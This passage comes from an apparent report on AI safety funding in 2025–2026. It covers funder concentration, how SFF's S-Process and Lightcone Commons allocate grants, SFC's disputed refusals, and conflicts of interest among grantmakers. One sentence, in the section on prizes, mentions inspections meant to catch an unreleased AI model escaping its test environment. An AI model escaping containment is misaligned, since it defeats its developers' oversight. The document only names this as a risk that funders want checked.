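The 2026 column mixes money already awarded with plans and guesses. SFF's figure is solid, since its main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Longview's $200 million is much weaker, because it was an aim given on a hiring page that has since been removed. A later advertisement said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund's $250 million is an estimate based on that statement. By November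 the foundation had not published a list of these grants. Its programme also covers defence against biological attacks and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money will go to work that few people in this field would consider part of it.

Some funders disclose little even about their past spending. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual totals. The $15 million figure for 2025 is an estimate, which also appears in Trace, a public database of grants. Trace's editors at Manifund describe such entries as best guesses for funders that don't report.

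The last column matters most to a new group. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient also publishes calls for particular kinds of project. One, launched in September 2026, offers sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million to people starting new AI safety organisations. But staff at Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic usually find grantees through their own research, so a founder unknown in the field has to start with the small funders.

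Small funders also make grants that are too small for large funders to handle easily. Coefficient's average listed grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, compared with $390,000 for SFF and $41,000 per project on Manifund. BlueDot's fastest programme has made 1,181 grants averaging about $3,000. Investigating a $3,000 grant as carefully as a $1.8 million one could cost more than the grant itself.

### How concentrated the money is

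Coefficient's $409 million was 72 per cent of the listed total in 2025, and its $1 billion would be 54 per cent in 2026. Economists sometimes measure concentration by the effective number of suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four equal funders count as four on this measure, while the thirteen funders in the table count as 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

These figures need correcting because the bulletin counts some money twice, for example when the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund. BlueDot also received $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient, so the money it grants may come from Coefficient. But excluding all of BlueDot's grants and the $2.8 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given through Manifund in 2026 raises Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point.

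What Coefficient's figures cover matters more. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from earlier in 2026, gave an expected total of around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion on AI alone, and counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. The September figure is probably better, because it came after the very large commitments made in August. If the $1 billion did still include $150 million for biosecurity, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 50 per cent.

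Coefficient's share for 2025 could be higher or lower than this estimate. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that money Coefficient's share falls to 67 per cent. However, Manifund took these figures from a public database that omits some grants. Coefficient's own total of $351 million for technical work, security and building up the field may exclude AI policy, on which its governance team spent more than $140 million. If the two sums don't overlap, Coefficient gave about $490 million to AI work in 2025, or 76 per cent of the total.

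Moskovitz's money also reaches the field by other routes. He supplied $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, nearly half of it, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Together with Coefficient's $1 billion, these sums make up 56 per cent of the 2026 total. But Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation). Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that these donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. If they supplied a fifth of its AI money in 2026 too, Moskovitz and Tuna's share would be about 45 per cent.

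That is probably too low. Luke Muehlhauser, who answered Karnofsky's criticisms as MIRI's director in 2012, now leads Coefficient's governance team. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus money from other donors.

The forecasts for the other funders matter more than any of these corrections, because most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on two unconfirmed sums, one from the OpenAI Foundation and one from Longview. If the OpenAI Foundation's grants didn't arrive in 2026 and Longview gave $75 million, its total for all causes in 2025, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 68 per cent, hardly lower than the year before.

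### Who paid the early organisations

The founding organisations have had a more varied set of backers than today's totals suggest.

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy's grants | Other large sources |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $2.1 million (2019), $7.7 million (2020) | Anonymous cryptocurrency donor, $15.6 million (2021); Buterin, about $4 million (2021) |
| FHI | £1.6 million (2017), up to £13.3 million (2018) | Oxford Martin School, about 60 per cent of income to 2016 |
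| FLI | $1.2 million (2015) | Musk, $10 million (2015); Buterin (2021) |
| CHAI | $5.6 million (2016), about $11 million over five years (2021) | Leverhulme Trust, $1.5 million over ten years |
| BERI | $0.4 million (2017) | Tallinn, more than $7 million by July 2022; SFF, $1.2 million recommended for other projects (2025) |

Only CHAI started with Open Philanthropy's money. The others already had backers, and Open Philanthropy then helped them grow. The table leaves out CSER, which has drawn on a mix of grants, and GCRI, which has never had a backer on this scale.

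Some of FHI's old funding now goes to its successors and neighbours. A grants list from about 2025 on Open Philanthropy's website includes $3.0 million in general support for GovAI, dated February 2025, and another $442,000 for its work in training and recruiting people. It also includes $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, so the funder was evidently still willing to support work at Oxford after the university's treatment of FHI. Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley received $775,000, in addition to the much smaller sum that BERI received on its behalf.

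Tallinn's priorities are closer to MIRI's present aims. According to Manifund, they include speed limits on AI development, committees with veto power, and off-switches, alongside more constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. A group that wants governments to restrict AI can therefore approach at least one large donor who has publicly said he wants the same.

### Company and government money

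AI companies and governments pay for a good deal of safety work, most of it done by their own staff. They give much less to outside researchers.

The largest pooled effort is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute runs with more than £27 million. The backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Nobody has published what each contributed, so the public share of the money is unknown. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

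Schmidt Sciences is funded by the technology fortune of Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, but it works like a conventional science foundation. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 academic projects, an average of $370,000 each. A second group of 21 projects followed in early 2026. It also joined Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on how AI systems interact with one another, worth up to $10 million. The call closed in August 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not announced any winners. An academic who needs to pay a doctoral student from October can't rely on a timetable like that.

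The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, awarded most of its $10 million safety fund in 2024 and 2025. It has announced no new grantees since December 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down. The fund's total over three years is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

Individual companies have since offered more, though often in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Supplying it would probably cost Nvidia less than that, and a laboratory can't pay salaries with it. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research, partly as those experts' time.

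Older foundations have barely begun to fund this work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. Sums like these would have mattered a lot in 2010, but many individual grants from SFF are now larger.

### One large funder or many?

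A dominant funder can be fast. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to approve $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. If Tsimerman had needed ten donors to give $1 million each, he would probably have spent months on meetings, and each donor might have waited for the others to commit.

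It can also make long commitments. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. With funding secured for that long, a director can offer researchers longer contracts than the short ones FHI relied on.

Muehlhauser adds experience to the list. His colleagues have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen what many of them led to, and hear private information about grantees. A new foundation would need years to learn as much. But a reader who replied to him thought one of those grants, to OpenAI, looked terrible in hindsight, and wanted Coefficient to explain publicly what had gone wrong. Other people benefit from a funder's experience only if the funder shares it, and a funder with few rivals is under little pressure to do that.

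Because funding is so concentrated, a staff shortage at one large funder can delay grants across the field. Muehlhauser wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. Another reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, asked why Coefficient couldn't copy SFF's method if it worked. The reader said that SFF's temporary evaluators moved millions after a month or two of work, and that they could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million.

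Muehlhauser replied that some good groups had funding gaps because they were looking for other donors, whose money was scarcer. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some were waiting for his staff to get to them. He also said that his team increasingly designed new organisations and recruited their founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. These reasons are fair, but the shortage of money from other donors and the wait for Coefficient's staff would matter much less if there were several other funders of Coefficient's size.

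The unilateralist's curse, FHI's idea about people who can each act alone, helps show how having more funders can save good projects but also let harmful ones through. Suppose each funder has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly backing a harmful one. If there are five funders who judge independently instead of one, the chance that the good project goes unfunded falls from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one funder backs the harmful project rises from 10 per cent to about 41 per cent.

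A field could reasonably want many funders for early research, since most unsuccessful research grants only waste money. But having more funders is more dangerous when one bad grant can hurt everyone, as a reckless publicity campaign or a project that speeds up AI development might, so the field could also reasonably want funders to consult each other more about the few proposals that might do harm.

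The example also assumes the five funders think independently, but real funders often don't. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. Tallinn and Moskovitz both give through SFF and Lightcone Commons. A list of donors can therefore make a grantee look more secure than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters and presents their variety as protection against changes in funding. Having several funders does protect FAR.AI somewhat, but without knowing each one's share, an outsider can't tell whether FAR.AI could survive losing the largest.

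The history of Timaeus, a small group that studied how AI models develop during training, is a good argument for having small funders alongside a big one. Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four "regrantors", people to whom Manifund had given budgets to award at their own discretion. It later merged with Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* tells this story to raise money, so it is probably one of Manifund's best cases, and somebody else might have funded Timaeus if Manifund had not. Still, Coefficient had a more established team to support partly because smaller donors had taken an early risk.

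Demand for such money far exceeds supply. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, finished giving away $1 million in small grants. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the applications, and dozens of those got nothing from the round.

### Gifts from AI company staff

The next large source of money may be people who work at AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to go public later in the year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that this would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated that if the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give about $40 billion a year, four to five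 times what the Gates Foundation spends. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be $400 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient's listed AI grants in 2025.

Share prices can fall, and people who intend to be generous often take years to start giving. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient, because the donors at Anthropic were many separate individuals. Few figures are available for what company staff have given so far. The roughly $200 million that Coefficient directed in 2025 for donors other than Good Ventures covers every cause and every kind of donor, so it sets only an upper limit on what company staff gave through Coefficient that year. Some funders won't take such money, including Astralis, which refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

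Coefficient is spending quickly in 2026 partly to build organisations that can use larger sums from new donors well when they arrive, since groups need time to hire and plan. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give, according to Muehlhauser. If most of the new donors take advice from the same few people, a group that Coefficient's staff have turned down will gain much less from the new money than the totals suggest.

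## Deciding who gets a grant

Funders of AI safety work choose grant recipients in several ways. Some employ staff to look for good projects. Others give one trusted person a budget, invite anyone to apply, or collect estimates from several part-time evaluators and use software to convert them into grant amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses this last method, called the S-Process, to award Jaan Tallinn's money.

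| Method | Examples | Who decides | Time to a decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led search | Coefficient Giving | An investigator and usually one approver | As little as 12 days | A large permanent staff |
| Single-person grant | Speculation Grants, Manifund regranting | One trusted individual | Days to weeks | Few checks on a mistake |
| Open call | grantmaking.ai, BlueDot | The funder's reviewers | Five days to three months or more | Applicants' time |
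| S-Process | SFF | Twelve evaluators and the funders | Six to eight months | Evaluators' time and long waits |

### Staff, trusted individuals and open calls

Coefficient's staff find most of their grantees themselves. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. Manifund has a staff of two, or one for every $4 million. Coefficient therefore moves more money per employee, but it puts far more effort into each grant. Its public lists show 232 grants for 2025, about three per person, while Manifund's two employees handled 144 projects.

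Small grants rarely justify that much attention, and in September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. BlueDot's own Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers Speculation Grants for faster funding. Around 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000 and can approve requests on their own. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the Speculators, who can stay anonymous. SFF says most recipients get the money within a month of approval. The Speculators' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

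Manifund's regrantors also decide alone, but publicly, so other donors can add money or object. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which mostly offers grants of $25,000–150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. By the end of September 2026 it had made five grants totalling $140,000.

An applicant has to convince only one of 40 Speculators, so a project can get money that the other 39 would have refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results give some idea of how often later evaluators disagree. SFF had already paid $6.74 million in Speculation Grants to groups that its evaluators went on to recommend. Of this, $0.59 million, or about 9 per cent, exceeded the amounts the evaluators recommended. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $434,000, but the evaluators recommended $289,000.

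The real figure for these quick, one-person decisions is probably higher than nine per cent. The $0.59 million consists entirely of overpayments to seven groups, and the evaluators recommended some funding for all seven. The sum therefore leaves out any applicant who received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation at all, which would be the clearest kind of disagreement.

Speculators also control who gets into the slower process. To be sure of a place in an S-Process round, an applicant needs to receive a Speculation Grant no later than two weeks after the deadline. An evaluator can let someone in without one, but this is rare. SFF reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure does not measure an applicant's chance of success.

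Open calls are the fairest method for people without connections, but most applicants are rejected. The organisers of grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of 581 applications and funded 33. A smaller call, for research on AI systems that accept correction, drew more than 100 applicants, eight of whom shared $132,000.

Applicants do much of the work in a grant competition. If the 548 unsuccessful applicants to grantmaking.ai had each spent five hours on the form, and their time was worth $50 an hour, they would have put in $137,000 worth of work competing for $1 million. Shorter forms reduce this waste, but they also give reviewers less information and make it easier to apply with a weak idea. In its new call for founders, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated, which suggests that writing an application now takes too little effort to show that the applicant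 is serious.

Open calls can also be slow. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its calls for training programmes and events. Schmidt Sciences was due to choose the winners of two AI safety calls in the summer of 2026 but had announced none by 1 November.

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed, because it pays after the work is done. SFF is offering $5–20 million, at least $5 million of it from Tallinn, to people who get leading AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision. The inspections would look for dangers such as an unreleased model escaping its test environment. However, few people can afford to work for years in the hope of a prize. SFF says it will also consider ordinary grants to help inspections start.

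### How the S-Process works

The "S" stands for simulation. SFF has used the method since its first round in 2019. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a separate company with ten staff, runs the rounds and develops the software. The part-time evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, change from round to round.

Each Recommender first estimates how much good each applicant would do with the next dollar. This value usually falls as the applicant gets more money. A small group might need its first $100,000 to keep its only researcher, but have only a vague plan for its fifth $100,000. The Recommender therefore draws a curve of this value for each applicant, which economists call a marginal utility function. Recommenders revise their curves after debating them with each other.

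The funder also draws curves, one for each Recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that Recommender direct another dollar. A funder who trusts one Recommender most can give that person the largest budget and still leave some money for the others, in case they notice something the first one missed. The software then simulates many ways of dividing the money among the Recommenders and shows what each division would fund. Finally, the funder adjusts the results.

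This example uses invented numbers, and all sums are in thousands of dollars. A funder has 260 to give and is considering two projects, A and B. The letters *a* and *b* stand for the total each project has received so far from any source.

| | Value of the next dollar to A | Value of the next dollar to B | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 | 10 − *a*/20 | 6 − *b*/20 | 200 |
| Recommender 2 | 4 − *a*/20 | 8 − *b*/20 | 60 |

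The funder's own curves determine each recommender's budget. Suppose the funder values the next dollar given to Recommender 1 at 10 − *x*/40, where *x* is what Recommender 1 already has, and the next dollar given to Recommender 2 at 8 − *y*/20, where *y* is what Recommender 2 already has. If each dollar goes where the funder values it more, Recommender 1 gets 200 of the 260 and Recommender 2 gets 60, at which point both curves have fallen to 5.

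Suppose Recommender 1 spends first. Recommender 1 gives the first 80 to A, after which the next dollar to A is worth 6, the same as the first dollar to B. Recommender 1 then splits the other 120 equally, which leaves A with 140 and B with 60. Recommender 2 now values the next dollar to A at 4 − 7 = −3, meaning that it would do harm, and the next dollar to B at 8 − 3 = 5. Recommender 2 therefore gives all 60 to B, so A ends with 140 and B with 120.

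Now suppose Recommender 2 spends first. Recommender 2 gives all 60 to B, because even the last of those dollars is worth 5 there, while a dollar at A is worth at most 4. For Recommender 1, the next dollar is then worth 10 at A and only 3 at B. Recommender 1 gives the first 140 to A, which lowers the value of the next dollar there to 3, and splits the last 60 evenly between the two projects. A ends with 170 and B with 90.

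30 has moved from B to A, although nobody has changed their mind about either project. Recommender 1 prefers A but also likes B, and can spend more on A when somebody else has already paid for most of B. Both recommenders would rather go second. By Recommender 1's own curves, the total value of every dollar is 1,270 when Recommender 1 goes first and 1,315 when Recommender 1 goes second. For Recommender 2, the figures are 475 and 670.

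The Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of the S-Process includes the falling curves, the funder's separate curves for the Recommenders, the simulations and the final adjustments. It does not specify who spends first, so the real software may avoid this problem. A funder copying the S-Process has to choose a rule for the spending order, since that rule can move as much money as a change in somebody's opinion.

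The S-Process gives more weight to enthusiasm than a committee vote would. A Recommender who thinks a project is the best in the round can fund it from their own budget, even if five others think little of it. This makes the process good at finding strange ideas early but worse at stopping harmful ones, because a Recommender who expects a project to do damage can't use their budget to reduce its funding.

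Since at least 2025 SFF has also used a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages the curves of all the real Recommenders, giving each person equal influence. In the illustration, its curves would be 7 − *a*/20 for A and 7 − *b*/20 for B, so it would divide any budget equally. It favours projects that many Recommenders like moderately, which can get little or nothing from the individual budgets.

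### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round had twelve Recommenders and one funder, Tallinn. Six Recommenders worked on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track for finding ways to avoid concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track for finding ways to use AI to help people with little power. They recommended $34.33 million in grants, well over the estimate of $10–20 million. None of the rounds since 2019 listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* finished below its estimate, so applicants can treat SFF's estimates as conservative.

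Applicants could tell very little from the track labels about where the money would come from. Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. Recommenders on all three tracks could fund any eligible application, and many funded applications outside their own track. SFF acknowledged that this made the distinction between the tracks less meaningful.

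The Recommenders' choices can differ widely from those of the Synthetic Mean Recommender. MIRI was to receive $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the three Freedom Track Recommenders and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The other $46,000 came from the Main Track, on which MIRI's chief executive and president both sat. The Synthetic Mean Recommender provided almost three-quarters of FAR.AI's $919,000 and more than half of GovAI's $756,000. MIRI's campaign to halt AI development has passionate supporters and many doubters, while few people in the field object to FAR.AI's work on finding weaknesses in AI systems.

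More than a quarter of the money, $9.71 million, was in matching pledges, which were new that year. A group receives this money only when other donors give too. To collect a full pledge of $300,000, a group that gets three dollars for each outside dollar must raise $100,000 elsewhere, while a group that gets 50 cents must raise $600,000. The software boosted applicants who accepted such terms by counting the outside money as part of what Tallinn's dollars would achieve.

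SFF wanted groups to rely less on a single donor, and matching gives them a strong reason to look for others. But the boost is too generous if those donors would have given anyway, because the software then credits Tallinn with money he didn't attract. The groups face a larger risk, since everything that MIRI, FAR.AI and METR were to receive beyond their Speculation Grants ($215,000 in MIRI's case) depended on matching.

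The Recommenders' curves continue past the point where Tallinn's money runs out, so they can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the Recommenders would have funded next. Donors can use this list for free, though a group may have raised money or changed its plans since the evaluation.

### The 2026 round

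The 2026 main round, at $63.13 million across 115 grants, was nearly twice as large, and it was more than double the top of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimate. Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz the rest. Manifund calls this the first SFF round for more than one funder, but the 2023 results on SFF's website already mention "Funders" in the plural.

| Who recommended the money | SFF's estimate | Result |
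|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six people | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track, three people | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track, three people | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $10.40 million |

Three people on a specialist track that SFF had planned to be small therefore directed almost half the money. This could be because the funders trusted those three most, or because the three saw more good uses for another dollar, and the totals alone don't show which. SFF also ran three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each had its own Recommenders and $2–4 million to give, and SFF expected the results in November.

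Recommenders and funders formally decide who gets money in an S-Process round. In 2026, SFC, the company that runs the process, also had a say, and declined to carry out some of the grants that evaluators recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote on 9 September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

SFC explained that it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen the public debate about AI. Most donors would accept the first rule, and a charity or company that moves other people's money has legal reasons to have one. The second is much harder to apply, because somebody has to predict how the public will react, and even a sincere, polite warning that AI may kill everyone will inflame some people.

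Tallinn openly favours restrictions on AI, so campaigners had good reason to apply. Shapira (2026), a Main Track Recommender who hosts a show about AI doom, encouraged them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* and described the philosophy as throwing everything at the problem. Recommenders who understood their task that way would naturally object when SFC applied a narrower standard to their choices. Late refusals also waste the Recommenders' work, since they draw their curves by comparing applicants and might have recommended different amounts for the others if they had known who would be refused.

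SFC consulted a new Advisory Organizations Panel on 30–35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people were still debating. It invited nine outside organisations and has named four of them: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They could give a positive or negative opinion on each grant or abstain.

People disagreed about how much power the panel had, partly because of SFC's own messages. SFC now says that the panel has no formal role in the S-Process and cannot decide anything, and that SFC's earlier communications wrongly presented it as able to approve or veto grants. Non-binding advice can still settle a case if the person receiving it always follows it, so to judge how much the panel's opinions mattered, an applicant would need to know how often SFC carried out a grant that most of the panel opposed. Three of the four named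 panel members had themselves been recommended for funding in SFF's 2025 round.

SFF published the results on 30 September, more than five months after the application deadline but within the month it had promised. Three days later it publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose work it had also supported in 2025. SFF said it had since learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing" and against its values. He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the grant.

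SFF had warned that details of some recommendations might change, and by mid-October the round's total was about $1.4 million lower than at the announcement. A group that signs a lease or hires someone on the day the results appear therefore risks committing money it may never receive, which it could avoid by waiting for the transfer. Waiting is hardest for the groups closest to running out of money, which have often spent most of the year hoping for this grant.

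### Nine minutes per application

Some of the strain came from the number of applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has been a Recommender four times, described the round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), published in July before the arguments about SFC's refusals became public. He reported that the Recommenders faced more than 200 applications, even after the Speculators had filtered out others, and that SFF expected them to spend about 30 hours on the whole task.

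A Recommender who spends 30 hours on 200 applications has nine minutes for each, with no time left for discussion. Mowshowitz says he has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but even tripling the hours would allow only 27 minutes per application. The twelve Recommenders and their synthetic average directed $63.13 million, about $5.3 million per person. Mowshowitz observed that someone doing 30 hours of work might allocate as much money as they will earn in their life.

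He already knew many of the applicants and still felt short of time. The procedure made this worse by requiring Recommenders to look at every application several times, often with little benefit, and to do much of the work in small pieces. He wrote that nobody could keep so many projects in their head and that "the process was clearly breaking down". He also found it hard to reduce many conflicting considerations to one number, the value of the next dollar, and did not know how to fix that without making the method even more complicated.

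In his first round, in 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find enough applications worth funding. In both 2024 and 2025, however, he reported having too many promising applications to investigate them all seriously, and he relied heavily on rules of thumb (*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz 2025). Those rules probably favour people the Recommenders already know, which weakens one of the main arguments for inviting applications from strangers.

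Mowshowitz still had a positive opinion of SFF overall. He thought the 2026 round had better software, more money and much better projects than earlier ones. His main suggestion was to let evaluators ignore most of the applications. He was about to become a paid evaluator for a new platform that does this, so he had some personal stake in the comparison with SFF.

### Lightcone Commons

The new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity behind LessWrong, runs it and earlier helped develop the S-Process. Oliver Habryka, who leads the project, kept the S-Process's falling curves and part-time evaluators but changed much of the rest.

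Evaluators choose which applications to study, so an expert on AI policy no longer has to form a view on a mathematics project. They can also recommend groups that have not applied. In Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, applicants describe their work, how they would use funding and who is involved, then give practical details. They can keep editing their answers after submitting them. Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons lets individuals apply without a fiscal sponsor, because Lightcone can sponsor them itself if their work qualifies as charitable.

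Funders also get more freedom. According to Lightcone Commons, they can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money, simulate where it would go, and leave if they dislike the result. They can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or bring in their own evaluators. SFF's Recommenders, by contrast, work for the funders of a particular round.

Lightcone Commons has an explicit rule for who spends first. Participants take turns, each putting money into whatever they value most at that moment. Turn-taking does not remove the difficulty in the illustration above. If the two Recommenders alternate in small, equal amounts, Recommender 2 soon spends all 60 on B, and Recommender 1 allocates the rest alone. The grants are again 170 for A and 90 for B. Recommender 2 has paid two-thirds of B's grant despite starting with less than a quarter of the total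 money.

Another rule deals with that unfairness. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project that costs $400,000, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. Recommender 2 in the illustration would pay only about 21 of B's 90 under this rule.

Habryka introduced the rule because charitable funders, unlike investors, prefer to be last. An early investor gets more of a company for each dollar, while a donor who waits may find that somebody else has paid. Cost-sharing reduces the reward for waiting, but a funder can still cheat by pretending not to care about a popular project. In the last example, this would save the smaller funder $100,000. Habryka considers the rule imperfect but good enough. Mowshowitz thinks that people can game the system a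 little but that others would notice. This is plausible in a small group whose members know each other's views, but less so if hundreds of new donors join.

Funders pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants. Lightcone keeps 3 per cent, and the evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that funders let them direct. Lightcone expected the first round to award about $45 million. The full fees on that would be $2.25 million, including up to $900,000 for the evaluators, or $60,000 each if divided equally among the fifteen people Lightcone had confirmed.

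Better pay could give evaluators the time that SFF's Recommenders lacked. It also rewards evaluators for attracting money, whether or not their choices turn out well. Lightcone records evaluators' recommendations so funders can judge them later, but most projects take years to show results, and an evaluator can earn fees from many rounds in that time.

The new platform is faster. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due two months later, and by 1 November some recipients knew what they would get. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that it would receive $275,000. Lightcone wants to move to monthly rounds, and Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks in early 2027. Some people, called direct grantors, have budgets they can spend immediately on urgent cases. If the next round funds a project that a direct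 grantor has already supported, the first money allocated to that project repays the grantor, so a grantor whose choices nobody else supports will run out of money.

A project that SFF turned down can apply to Lightcone Commons, though it may encounter some of the same funders and evaluators. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both. The first fifteen evaluators included Yudkowsky, Habryka, and two of SFF's 2025 Recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares. They know the field well, and several have argued about it with one another for more than a decade. Newcomers whose work doesn't fit those arguments may do better with an open call such as BlueDot's, which gives a decision within a week.

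## Handling conflicts of interest

Many of the people who award grants in this field founded, run or used to work for organisations that apply for them. A conflict of interest arises when someone who has to judge fairly also has a job, a friendship or an investment that could bias the judgement. Having a conflict isn't misconduct, but the person who has it may not notice their own bias. The usual remedy is recusal, which means taking no part in the decision.

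### People with several roles

The six people below did not hold all of these roles at the same time.

| Person | Organisations | Funders and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded CSER (2012) and FLI (2014) | Has funded SFF's grants since 2019; led an investment round in Anthropic (2021) |
| Andrew Critch | Founded BERI (2017) | Co-developed the S-Process; sits on the board of SFC, the company that runs it; Speculator (2025) |
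| Oliver Habryka | Runs Lightcone Infrastructure | Co-developed the S-Process; Speculator (2025); runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it (2026) |
| Stuart Russell | Founded CHAI (2016); heads IASEAI, the association for safe and ethical AI | Advises FLI, which gave IASEAI $1.95 million in 2025 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator at FHI, then founding executive director of CSER | SFF Recommender (2025) |
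| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded GiveWell (2007) | Co-founded Open Philanthropy; on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021; joined Anthropic in 2025 |

Tallinn gives away his own money, so he doesn't cheat anyone by favouring an institute he helped to start. His being both funder and co-founder matters more to people who treat an SFF grant as an independent endorsement.

Critch's position is more unusual. *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), credits the method to him, Tallinn and Habryka. Manifund lists him as one of SFC's two board members, and SFC can decline to carry out a grant that the evaluators want. He also had a Speculator's budget in 2025, when BERI was to receive $1.23 million from SFF's round. That money was for other groups' projects and the funders have the final say, so it is hard to see what he would gain. But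 an applicant on bad terms with him might have to deal with him at several stages.

In 2025 the Main Track, which included MIRI's president Nate Soares, recommended $1.245 million for Habryka's Lightcone. In 2026 Soares became a paid evaluator at Lightcone Commons. Nothing suggests a bargain, and no outsider knows how Soares rated Lightcone. But Habryka and Soares may judge each other's organisations again next year, which gives them a reason to judge favourably.

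Past ties are harder to write rules about. Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI long ago, so a rule about current employers would not have stopped him from evaluating Nick Bostrom's new Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In 2025 the evaluators recommended $60,000 for it, including $29,000 from Ó hÉigeartaigh's track. The recommendation did not change the amount, because a Speculator had already approved $80,000 and SFF uses the larger figure.

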